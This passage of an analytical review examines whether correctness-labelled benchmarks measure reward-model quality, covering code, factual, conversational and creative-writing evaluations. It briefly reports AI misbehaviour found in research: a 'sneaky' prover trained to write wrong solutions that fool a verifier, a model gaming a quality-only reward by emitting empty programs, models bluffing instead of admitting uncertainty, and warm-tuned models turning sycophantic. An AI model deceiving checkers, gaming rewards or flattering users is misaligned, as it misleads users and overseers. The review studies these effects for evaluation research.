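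In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. A little over half of the pairs test correctness, and the rest test speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Many pairs are versions of a GitHub file before and after a change that the project merged and whose purpose several language models agreed on. About two thirds of the speed pairs contain a slow and a fast solution to the same contest problem, and running the programs confirmed the difference. These pairs are probably the cleanest test of how well a reward model ranks correct programs against each other. For some of the reward models, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

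| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B (code) | 82 | 56 | 61 | 59 | 58 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (mathematics) | 85 | 62 | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89 | 61 | 66 | 66 | 73 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87 | 65 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88 | 67 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94 | 85 | 95 | 88 | 95 |

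AceCodeRM, which learned from the results of running code, isn't far above guessing on anything but correctness. AceMath and Skywork are about two points apart on correctness, but Skywork leads by 16 points on readability and 19 on security. Anyone comparing only their correctness scores would miss these differences.

Some of the low scores may not reflect mistakes. Each label covers a single quality, and a faster program can be harder to read, so a reward model that weighs all qualities together could reasonably prefer the slower one. Themis-RM, which Paul and colleagues trained themselves, had an advantage because its prompt can name the quality to judge. It was also trained on pairs gathered in much the same way as the test pairs, although from other projects and earlier dates. Its results show that a scalar reward model can learn these rankings, but not that maintainers would merge the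 code it prefers.

The generative reward model R3-Qwen3-14B got 57% on correctness but only 25% on readability, far worse than guessing. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scores that such models write out. Two working programs often get the same score, and a tie presumably counts as a wrong answer.

Most benchmarks also don't test how reward models rank incorrect answers against each other, although a program that fails one test in fifty is usually more useful than one that doesn't run. The Themis benchmark includes 37 pairs built from programs that pass most but not all of their tests. Most reward models did badly on these pairs, but 37 is a very small sample.

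Builders could label more of these pairs than they do. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) distinguish qualities with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those without one, such as efficiency and conciseness. Builders can still label a pair for efficiency by timing both programs on the same computer, even though no test can prove that either is the fastest possible. Readability is harder to label because even experienced programmers disagree about it.

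### What users reward besides working code

Maintainers of large projects judge code strictly, but ordinary users might care only that it runs. In *SWE-IF*, first released in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. They wrote 30 instructions about how code should look, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. The instructions include a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function, and a particular style of documentation. They added these instructions to a set of practical coding tasks and a set of contest problems, then tested 31 models.

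Each model got one score for solving the original problems and another for following a single added instruction. Zhong and colleagues combined the two:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

They varied α from 0 to 1 and measured how well the combined score correlated with LMArena coding ratings, which are based on more than 800,000 votes and cover 30 of the 31 models. On the practical tasks, the best α was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks. The best weights on the contest problems were similar, and in every case the combined score correlated clearly better with the ratings than either score alone. On practical tasks, instruction following alone had a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher than correctness alone, while correctness correlated better on contest problems.

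GPT-5 and GPT-4o illustrate why correctness alone did poorly on the practical tasks. GPT-5 solved fewer of the original problems than GPT-4o (46.5% against 49.8%), but its style-adjusted rating was higher (1467 against 1352), which corresponds to winning about 66% of votes between the two.

The search over α includes 0 and 1, so the best combination can't do worse than either score alone on the same models, and only the size of the gain is informative. A weight of 0.4 doesn't mean that following instructions makes up 40% of what users want, because the weight also depends on how widely each score varies between models. The best weight also differs greatly between the two kinds of correlation, which is another reason not to read much into either number.

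The analysis also compares models rather than individual responses. Newer models tend to be better at many things, so voters could have been responding to qualities that improved alongside instruction following. LMArena's visitors also weren't voting on these instructions. The finding suggests that coding users reward more than correctness, but it doesn't measure how often a voter would prefer one working program to another because of its style.

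Adding the instructions also made models solve fewer problems, even though none of the instructions asked for a change in what the program does. Zhong and colleagues report that with five instructions in the prompt, the share of problems solved fell by averages of 5.85% and 6.61% relative to the original share. A reward model may therefore have to compare a program that works with one that follows the instructions, and it needs some way to weigh the two.

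### Correct solutions that are hard to follow

In mathematics, the quality of a correct response depends mostly on what a reader can do with it. For example, one solution for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers pairs 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, to make 25 pairs of 100. Another adds the numbers one at a time. A third uses the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n². All three reach 2,500 by correct reasoning, so even a perfect check of the reasoning would score them equally. A student who wants to know why the answer is 2,500 would prefer the first, and someone filling in a spreadsheet would probably prefer the third.

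A valid proof can still skip the hard step with "it is easy to see", or work through hundreds of cases without showing why the theorem is true. Formal proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, but they don't measure whether a mathematician could learn something from the proof or reuse its idea.

Researchers call a solution legible if a reader can easily follow and check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed that when they trained a model solely for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions became harder for people to check.

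Their remedy is a game between models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect ones that it accepts. After each round, the verifier is retrained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones. The sneaky prover learns to imitate any superficial cue that the verifier accepts, which keeps the verifier from relying on such cues.

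People with limited time also judged the solutions. As the provers were trained, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training the provers to write for a weak verifier therefore made correct solutions easier for people to check, at least on simple problems, but it also taught the sneaky prover to write more convincing wrong ones.

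A larger example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers and a fixed output format. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) says that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. This only partly supports the 2024 finding, because the hard-to-read text was the model's working and not a solution written for a reader. The small drop in performance also suggests that some of the harm can be repaired with little loss, provided that training rewards legibility. Correctness pairs can't show whether a reward model would reward legibility, because they never compare a clear correct solution with an obscure correct one.

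### Whether correctness has to come first

A defender of correctness labels can reply that the other qualities matter little without correctness. A fast, well-documented program is of little use if it returns the wrong answer, so it makes sense to test correctness first.

Code that fails its tests is rarely good enough to merge, as far as the limited evidence suggests. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and wasn't random, but it suggests that failing the tests nearly rules out a merge. In its 2025 study, METR also estimated that passing patches needed 26 minutes of further work on average. The overall average of 42 minutes implies about 48 minutes for failing ones. Training that ignores correctness can also produce useless code. *Beyond Passing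 Tests* (2026), a review of attempts to improve the quality of generated code, describes a model that was rewarded only for quality and learned to produce empty programs or comments, which have no style errors.

However, correctness can be necessary for the other qualities without predicting them. When Paul and colleagues trained reward models on one kind of pair at a time, they found that training on one quality gave some help with others. Training on correctness pairs helped with the other qualities more than training on those qualities helped with correctness. They attribute this to GitHub changes that fix a fault and tidy the code at the same time, so the difference may partly reflect how they gathered the pairs. Still, the reward model trained on all five qualities outperformed every model trained on just one, even on that model's own quality.

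In one comparison cited by *Beyond Passing Tests*, 36.6% of the correct programs from a policy trained only for correctness were slow, compared with 15.0% under an alternative method. Conversely, several methods that made programs faster also made more of them wrong. Only 15 of the 124 studies in the review checked for such side effects by measuring a quality that the training wasn't meant to improve.

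If correctness comes first, D belongs below A, which is just as tidy and works. But the labels also put D below C, which works but is slow and unreadable, and the reply doesn't defend that ranking. D might need a one-character correction, while C needs rewriting, so a programmer who plans to maintain the code could sensibly choose D. METR's averages suggest that such cases are the exception, but a benchmark made of correctness pairs will mark the reward model wrong whenever it scores a program like D above one like C.

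## What correctness labels omit in factual and conversational answers

Even when a factual question has one right answer, responses can differ in ways that a correctness label misses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who won Euro 2024?" to teach raters how to weigh mistakes. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. Another gives the right date and city but names England. Raters should prefer the first response, even though it has two mistakes and the other has one, because the user asked who won.

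A checker that looks only for "Spain" would match the raters' judgment. A stricter checker that rejects any response containing a false statement would reject both. But it would accept "The final took place in Berlin on 14 July", which is true but doesn't answer the question.

### True answers that don't help

A response can answer a question without helping the person who asked it. Suppose someone spills red wine on a shirt an hour before a wedding and asks how to remove the stain. Advice to soak the shirt overnight may be sound, but it would take too long to help.

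*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely correctness and helpfulness go together. At least three people rated each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, including correctness. The table shows how strongly each of the four correlates with helpfulness, where 1 is the maximum, in this dataset and an earlier one, HelpSteer.

| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
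|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings is weaker support for correctness labels than it seems, because the raters' idea of correctness was broader than a checker's. The guidelines call the scale "Correctness/Completeness", and a response loses points for leaving out something the prompt required. Raters would probably mark down the overnight soak response, while a checker that only compares statements with known facts would accept it. The same people also gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised both.

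Even with a narrower definition, the correlation would depend on how much the responses vary. For example, HelpSteer2's responses came from stronger models than HelpSteer's, and most were coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average). Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, probably because raters had fewer incoherent responses to mark down, not because they cared less about coherence. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor for the same reason, since it now accounted for more of the difference in helpfulness between responses. As models make fewer mistakes, correctness's correlation with helpfulness should also fall.

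In HelpSteer2, the part of the helpfulness ratings that correctness doesn't predict has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. By a rough calculation, if the correctness ratings varied only a third as much and nothing else changed, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness would drop from 0.94 to about 0.69.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a pair of equally correct responses that differ in helpfulness. The prompt asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted one word. Correctness labels can't rank these two responses, just as they couldn't rank the working programs A and C.

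People also mention clarity about as often as correctness when they explain their choices. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons that HelpSteer3's raters wrote and found words related to correctness in 49.4% of them, words related to coherence (such as "clear" or "irrelevant") in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. On science and mathematics prompts, correctness words appeared in 62.4% of the reasons. Raters mentioned clarity this often even though their guidelines put correctness ahead of it. The counts are rough, because a keyword search misses many reasons and the correctness list includes words such as "missing" and "informative".

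### Admitting that the answer is unknown

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models keep guessing like this partly because most tests reward it.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing pays however small p is. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

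p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of a date, the choice works out as follows.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 (t = 50%) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 9 (t = 90%) | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 | 0 | "I don't know" |

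"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Four of the nine are sources of PPE's prompts and labels (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and the hardest level of MATH). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses against a rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing made-up facts.

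Correctness pairs inherit these labels, but they cause a slightly different problem. Since "I don't know" counts as incorrect, it can only appear in a pair opposite a correct response, and the reward model should score it lower. That much is reasonable. But a wrong answer counts as incorrect too, so no pair compares "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and this comparison decides whether a policy trained with the reward model will learn to bluff. Let c, u and w be the reward model's scores for a correct answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A guess earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, which is more than u when

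p > (u − w) / (c − w)

Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 2, "I don't know" 1 and a wrong answer 0. A policy trained with it should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. If another reward model gives "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer 1, the policy should always guess, because even a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know". Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, because both score correct answers above wrong ones.

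This example also assumes that the reward model can distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. If it can't do this for dates, it will give a confident wrong date the same score as the correct one, and the average score for guessing will be even higher.

The HelpSteer guidelines cover the missing comparison. In HelpSteer2, raters should score a response that declines to answer for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. In HelpSteer3, a response loses no points for correctly explaining that its knowledge ends before the event in question. Preference pairs collected under these rules can therefore test whether a reward model prefers admitting a limit to making up an answer, which correctness pairs can't test.

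Kalai and colleagues studied how tests score language models, so their argument doesn't show that existing reward models penalise hedged answers. A reward model trained on people's choices might penalise or reward hedging, depending on who made the choices. Trained raters will favour an honest refusal over an invented answer if their guidelines call for it, while casual voters may just prefer the more confident response.

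There is better evidence that the size of the reward for abstaining matters. The 2026 paper *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* trained models on questions with checkable answers and added a fixed reward for "I don't know", which amounts to choosing u directly. It reports that changing this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. A moderate reward made wrong answers much less common without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

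Partial answers are harder to handle. "Some time in autumn" is true of Kalai's birthday and gives the user some information, but a checker that expects a date will give it zero, the same score as a wrong date in March. The vague answer may be enough for a user who is just curious, but not for one who is planning a party.

### Kindness and accuracy

Correctness labels also leave out kindness of tone, and a kinder tone may reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five language models on the results. They then gave each original model and its warm copy factual and medical questions with known answers.

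The warm copies' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9 points). The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than these averages. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

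On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm copies did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. An evaluator using only those tests would have missed most of the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these copies were about as accurate as the originals or better. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

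*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this explanation. Using comparison models trained on the same data, it attributes much of the loss in accuracy to the change in training data rather than to the warm rewriting. The cold copies seem to count against this, since they learned from the same conversations and lost little accuracy. But the cause is still uncertain, because the cold replies were also more concise and direct, which might have offset some of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

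The newer paper still reports a trade-off. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs. Of the paper's results, this one most closely resembles what happens when a reward model favours a kind tone. Across the experiments, the effects of warmth varied with the task, the model and the training method.

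A reply can also be kind without agreeing with everything the user says. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated critical replies as the least warm, but in most conditions warmth ratings fell when replies became flattering. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where ratings rose again for the most flattering replies.

Suppose a user writes that her grandmother died last night. She wants to mention her grandmother's favourite piece, *Clair de lune*, at the funeral and asks who wrote it. One reply is "Claude Debussy. Published in 1905." The other offers condolences, names Debussy, and suggests a sentence about what the piece meant to her grandmother, but wrongly gives the publication year as 1903.

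If the checker compares only the composer's name, both replies are correct and there is no pair. If it rejects any reply that contains a false statement, the reward model should prefer the cold reply. Most people would probably choose the kind one, because she asked about the composer and an error of two years is unlikely to matter at a funeral. But suppose she had asked whether she could take her sleeping pills after several glasses of wine, and the cold reply was "No" while the kind one assured her that it would be fine just this once. The cold reply would clearly be better. The stricter checker gives the same labels in both cases, because they record that a reply contains an error but not how much harm the error could do.

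Ideally, she would get a reply that is both kind and accurate, and there is no dilemma if the policy can write one. But a reward model often has to rank imperfect drafts, and human ratings may give it little guidance for conversations like these. Raters for HelpSteer3 skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and the example in their guidelines is a question from someone who feels depressed or suicidal.

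### How much accuracy a better tone is worth

Developers could try to settle such choices by giving each quality a weight. Let c be a response's accuracy and t the quality of its tone, each from 0 to 1, and compare two reward functions:

strict score = 0.9c + 0.1t

gentle score = 0.6c + 0.4t

In a correctness pair, c is 1 for the correct response and 0 for the incorrect one. The hardest pair to rank has a correct response with the worst possible tone and an incorrect one with the best. The strict function scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the gentle function scores them 0.6 and 0.4. Both functions therefore score the correct response higher in every possible correctness pair.

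Suppose a user asks for an opinion on their plan to open a restaurant. A blunt reply covers nearly all the plan's weaknesses, while an encouraging one leaves some out.

| Reply | Accuracy | Tone | Strict score | Gentle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Encouraging | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The strict function ranks the blunt reply higher, while the gentle function ranks the encouraging one higher. The blunt reply scores 0.2 more on accuracy and 0.6 less on tone, so it wins only if accuracy has more than three times the weight of tone. Accuracy has 9 times the weight of tone in the strict function and 1.5 times in the gentle one. Ranking every possible correctness pair correctly shows only that accuracy has more weight than tone.

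Real benchmarks establish even less. When the same model writes both responses, as in PPE, their tones are probably similar. If the tone scores never differ by more than 0.2, a function that puts three quarters of its weight on tone and one quarter on accuracy will also score 100%.

The reward models in *HelpSteer2* use an explicit trade-off between correctness and brevity. Each model predicts ratings for the five qualities and adds them up using fixed weights. In the model built on Llama 3 70B, correctness has a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, so two extra points of verbosity cancel out one extra point of correctness. Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, so the penalty for verbosity may differ from what users would choose.

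Separate safety tests don't fix this either. They mostly use clear cases and provide little evidence of how much detail a reward model would trade for a slightly safer answer. Correctness labels also don't show whether a more exact answer is worth an extra hour of the user's effort.

Asking people for the right weights would also be difficult, because people disagree about them. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known Anthropic dataset, where guessing would give about 50%. They list trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness among the reasons for the disagreement. A single set of weights will therefore suit some users better than others.

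### When people prefer the correct answer

These cases test Frick and colleagues' assumption that experts always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The assumption is safest when a mistake would have serious consequences and the responses are otherwise similar. PPE comes fairly close to meeting the second condition, because one model writes both responses and many of the prompts are exam questions, where the answer is most of what a user wants. HelpSteer3's raters were instructed to call an entirely correct response "much better" than one with a major mistake, so their ratings aren't independent evidence that people have this preference.

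The assumption is weakest when the mistake is small and the responses differ a lot in other ways, as with the two replies about *Clair de lune*. The assumption also doesn't account for how the model arrived at the correct answer. An expert who knows Kalai's birthday will prefer a lucky guess to "I don't know". But a user who has to rely on the model can't tell the lucky guesses from the others, and a model that guesses when it is 30% sure will be wrong on 70% of those guesses if its confidence is accurate. So even if the assumption holds for every pair, it can favour a policy that users wouldn't want.

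Non-experts can miss a mistake, as with the pencil problem, and a warm style may make this more likely. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its conversational style was warm. The effect on agreement with correct answers was not significant, and only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments. This result isn't strictly a counterexample to the assumption, because the assumption is only about experts and agreeing with an answer isn't the same as preferring it.

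We can separate the two kinds of case by asking whether someone would still choose the incorrect response after learning about the mistake. The woman planning the funeral would probably keep the kind reply and correct the year, but if she had asked about the sleeping pills, she would want the cold, correct reply.

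## Whether accuracy on checkable pairs carries over to open-ended tasks

A reward model's overall accuracy depends on both checkable and open-ended requests. Let w be the share of requests that are checkable, a the reward model's pairwise accuracy on those, and b its pairwise accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If 30% of requests are checkable and the reward model is 90% accurate on them, they contribute 27 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The other requests can contribute from 0 to 70 points, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. If we assume that the reward model does at least as well as guessing (50%) on open-ended requests, the range is 62% to 97%, which is still too wide to be much use.

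A reward model can score higher than another on correctness pairs and still be less accurate overall. Suppose one model is 95% accurate on checkable requests and 55% accurate on open-ended ones, and another is 80% and 70% accurate. If 30% of requests are checkable, their overall accuracies are 67% and 73%.

Even the upper limit of 97% is generous, because people often split over open-ended pairs and no reward model can agree with both sides.

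The score on correctness pairs therefore tells us about overall accuracy only if a predicts b, and arithmetic can't establish that it does.

### Why the two might go together

AI safety researchers sometimes call checkable tasks "crisp" and open-ended ones "fuzzy". There are decent reasons to expect a reward model that judges crisp tasks well to judge fuzzy ones well too. Judging either kind requires understanding the request, following a long response and noticing contradictions. Open-ended responses also have checkable parts, such as whether a cover letter names the right employer or a weekly workout plan has seven days. And a developer who starts from a stronger language model or collects better training data will probably improve both kinds of judgement.

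Accuracy on checkable pairs may not carry over to open-ended tasks, mainly because noticing a fault is a different skill from deciding how much it matters. The strict and gentle scoring functions for the restaurant plan both ranked every possible correctness pair correctly, but they gave different replies the higher score. A poem may not have any faults to notice.

Test theory, the study of how exams and psychological tests measure things, has names for two problems that can both make a high score on correctness pairs misleading. The construct is what the test is supposed to measure, in this case how well a reward model tracks intent. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as correctness pairs leave out emails and advice. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a preference for short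 programs. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, so matching the programs in each pair by length would remove length as a clue, but the test would still leave out emails and advice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the broader idea of construct validity to language-model benchmarks.

### Creative writing without obvious mistakes

The most direct way to look for underrepresentation is to test reward models on pairs where correctness doesn't determine which response is better. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The prompts cover 51 types of writing in eight genres, and include a request for a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which the family now uses as a cupboard.

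Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, inconsistent facts or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

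Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. The paper compares this with the 95% reward models reach on RewardBench and concludes that current training mostly teaches them to detect objective errors. Three generative reward models did better, with an accuracy of 81.8% according to the abstract.

The 81.8% figure is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the English pairs only. The three generative models each have one score per language, and these six scores average 64.6%, with a low of 50.3%.

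The 52.7% is also an average of very different results. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, almost nine standard errors above chance, so it was not guessing. AceMath-7B got 46.8%, but its developers built it to judge mathematics, so it would be an unlikely choice for judging poems.

There also seems to be a mistake in the results. The English scores for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres, including 21.7% for scripts and 33.9% for fiction. In the eighth they differ by exactly one point, yet their averages are the same. Two unrelated models, one nearly four times the size of the other, wouldn't produce this by chance. Leaving out AceMath and the doubtful English row for Skywork-Gemma raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.9%. That is still low, but it now depends on only three models, all from 2024.

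Ying and colleagues emphasize how much each model's accuracy varies by genre. One model's accuracy falls to 18.2% on Chinese poetry, while another's reaches 81.8%. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has 11 pairs and that these two models got 2 and 9 of them right.

The lengths aren't well matched either. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer (about 960 and 790). A reward model that favours longer responses could therefore score above 50% without judging literary quality. This might explain part of the 81.8%, but not the low scalar scores. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a baseline that only counts words.

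A bigger gap for this question is that the paper doesn't test the same reward models on correctness pairs. Liu and colleagues did test three of the four scalar models on other benchmarks. The table combines the two sets of results, assuming that both papers used the same versions of the models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, correctness | Writing, English | Writing, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
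| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 60.3% | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 60.1% | 46.8% (doubtful) | 51.2% |

The drop from 95% looks large mostly because the comparison is with RewardBench. On PPE's correctness pairs, which are much harder, the three models average about 59%, and on writing they average about 54%. So they were only slightly worse at judging writing than at judging hard questions with known answers. But the ranking of the models counts against the idea that accuracy on checkable pairs predicts accuracy on writing. RM-Mistral has the lowest score on both RewardBench and PPE and the highest on writing in both languages, though with only three models, that could easily be luck.

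DeepSeek-R1, a language model used as a judge, is a clearer example. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it gets 78.8% on JudgeBench, far above GPT-4o's 59.8%, but only 49.3% on the English writing pairs and 52.0% on the Chinese ones. Evidently, a judge can be good at finding correct answers and still do about as well as guessing when predicting which story these annotators will prefer.

Some judges did worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3 got 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell the responses apart, so it must have preferred something that the annotators tended to dislike. Others did reasonably well, including Doubao-1.5-Pro with 68.7% in English and Gemini-2.5-Pro with 65.7%. The average for all 14 judges, 53.9%, doesn't show this disagreement about what good writing is.

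### Stories that Reddit readers preferred

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) got much higher scores on creative writing in *LitBench*. Their 2,480 test pairs are stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write short fiction in response to a prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the correct choice. To make the votes more trustworthy, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs in which the two stories had similar totals. They also required the winning story to be the later one, so that it couldn't win just by being visible for longer, and removed pairs until longer stories won as often as shorter ones.

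The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Other large models agreed on around 70%, and small open models on 56–60%. Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on 43,827 similar pairs from earlier years, and the best scalar model reached 78%.

A scalar reward model can learn to predict people's taste in fiction if it trains on examples of that taste. This counts against one explanation in *Beyond Correctness*, that judging writing may require a model to reason in words before giving a verdict. In LitBench, a generative model trained to write out its reasons was less accurate (72%) than the version that answered directly.

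LitBench's best models trained on the same kind of votes that its test uses, and the four scalar models in *Beyond Correctness* had no such training, so the gap between 78% and 52.7% doesn't show that one team found a link where the other didn't. It is fairer to compare general-purpose judges, which got about 70% on LitBench and 54% on the other benchmark. People wrote LitBench's stories, which may differ more in quality than the other benchmark's responses from 20 language models. Upvotes also reflect what the forum enjoys, and Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. A judge trained on a lot of Reddit text might have learned this preference.

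Fein and colleagues also tested whether their scalar model's accuracy carries over to new material. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used the reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt, and asked 46 people to compare the two. People preferred the story the model ranked best 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, and the model was 78% accurate on much closer pairs of Reddit stories. If accuracy drops this much between Reddit stories and machine-written stories, we should expect accuracy on mathematics problems to carry over even less well to stories.

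### Correctness scores beside human votes

Individual models can show that judging correct answers well doesn't guarantee judging everything else well, but measuring how often the two go together requires many reward models with scores on both. Liu and colleagues tested 24 older scalar reward models on the correctness pairs in PPE and JudgeBench. They also tested them on PPE's votes from Chatbot Arena and on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday request and takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, with human checks.

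According to test theory, two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. The table applies them to these four tests, using correlations calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out two models, internlm2-1.8b and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, that did unusually badly on all four.

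| Tests compared | What they measure | All 24 models | Without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness and JudgeBench | Correctness, correctness | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| PPE votes and RMB | Preference, preference | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PPE correctness and PPE votes | Correctness, preference | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| PPE correctness and RMB | Correctness, preference | 0.41 | −0.16 |
| JudgeBench and PPE votes | Correctness, preference | 0.58 | 0.36 |
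| JudgeBench and RMB | Correctness, preference | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The last column is roughly what we would see if judging correctness and predicting preferences were separate skills. Tests of the same kind have correlations of 0.40 and 0.61, while correlations between tests of different kinds average about 0.15. But 22 models are too few for precise estimates. The 95% range for the correlation between PPE correctness and PPE votes is about −0.2 to 0.6, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of these models share training data or a base model.

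The figure of 0.24 is also less damning because even two tests of correctness correlate at only 0.40. The 22 models are similar in strength, all scoring between 56% and 65% on PPE correctness, so small quirks of each test have a large effect on the ranking. JudgeBench adds further noise because it has only 350 pairs.

The correlation between PPE correctness and PPE votes is much higher when the models vary more. Adding the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which score 67–87% on correctness and 65–80% on votes, raises it from 0.58 to 0.94. Someone who saw only the 0.94 would conclude that correctness pairs measure nearly everything that matters.

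The most likely reason that scores on correctness and votes rise together is that some models are better at nearly everything. Liu and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen3 on the same 26 million pairs. From the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (8 billion), the score on correctness rose from 68.3% to 75.1% and the score on votes from 65.3% to 70.6%. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-8B raised them further, to 83.4% and 77.3%. In both comparisons, changing the base model improved both scores, so neither improvement had to cause the other.

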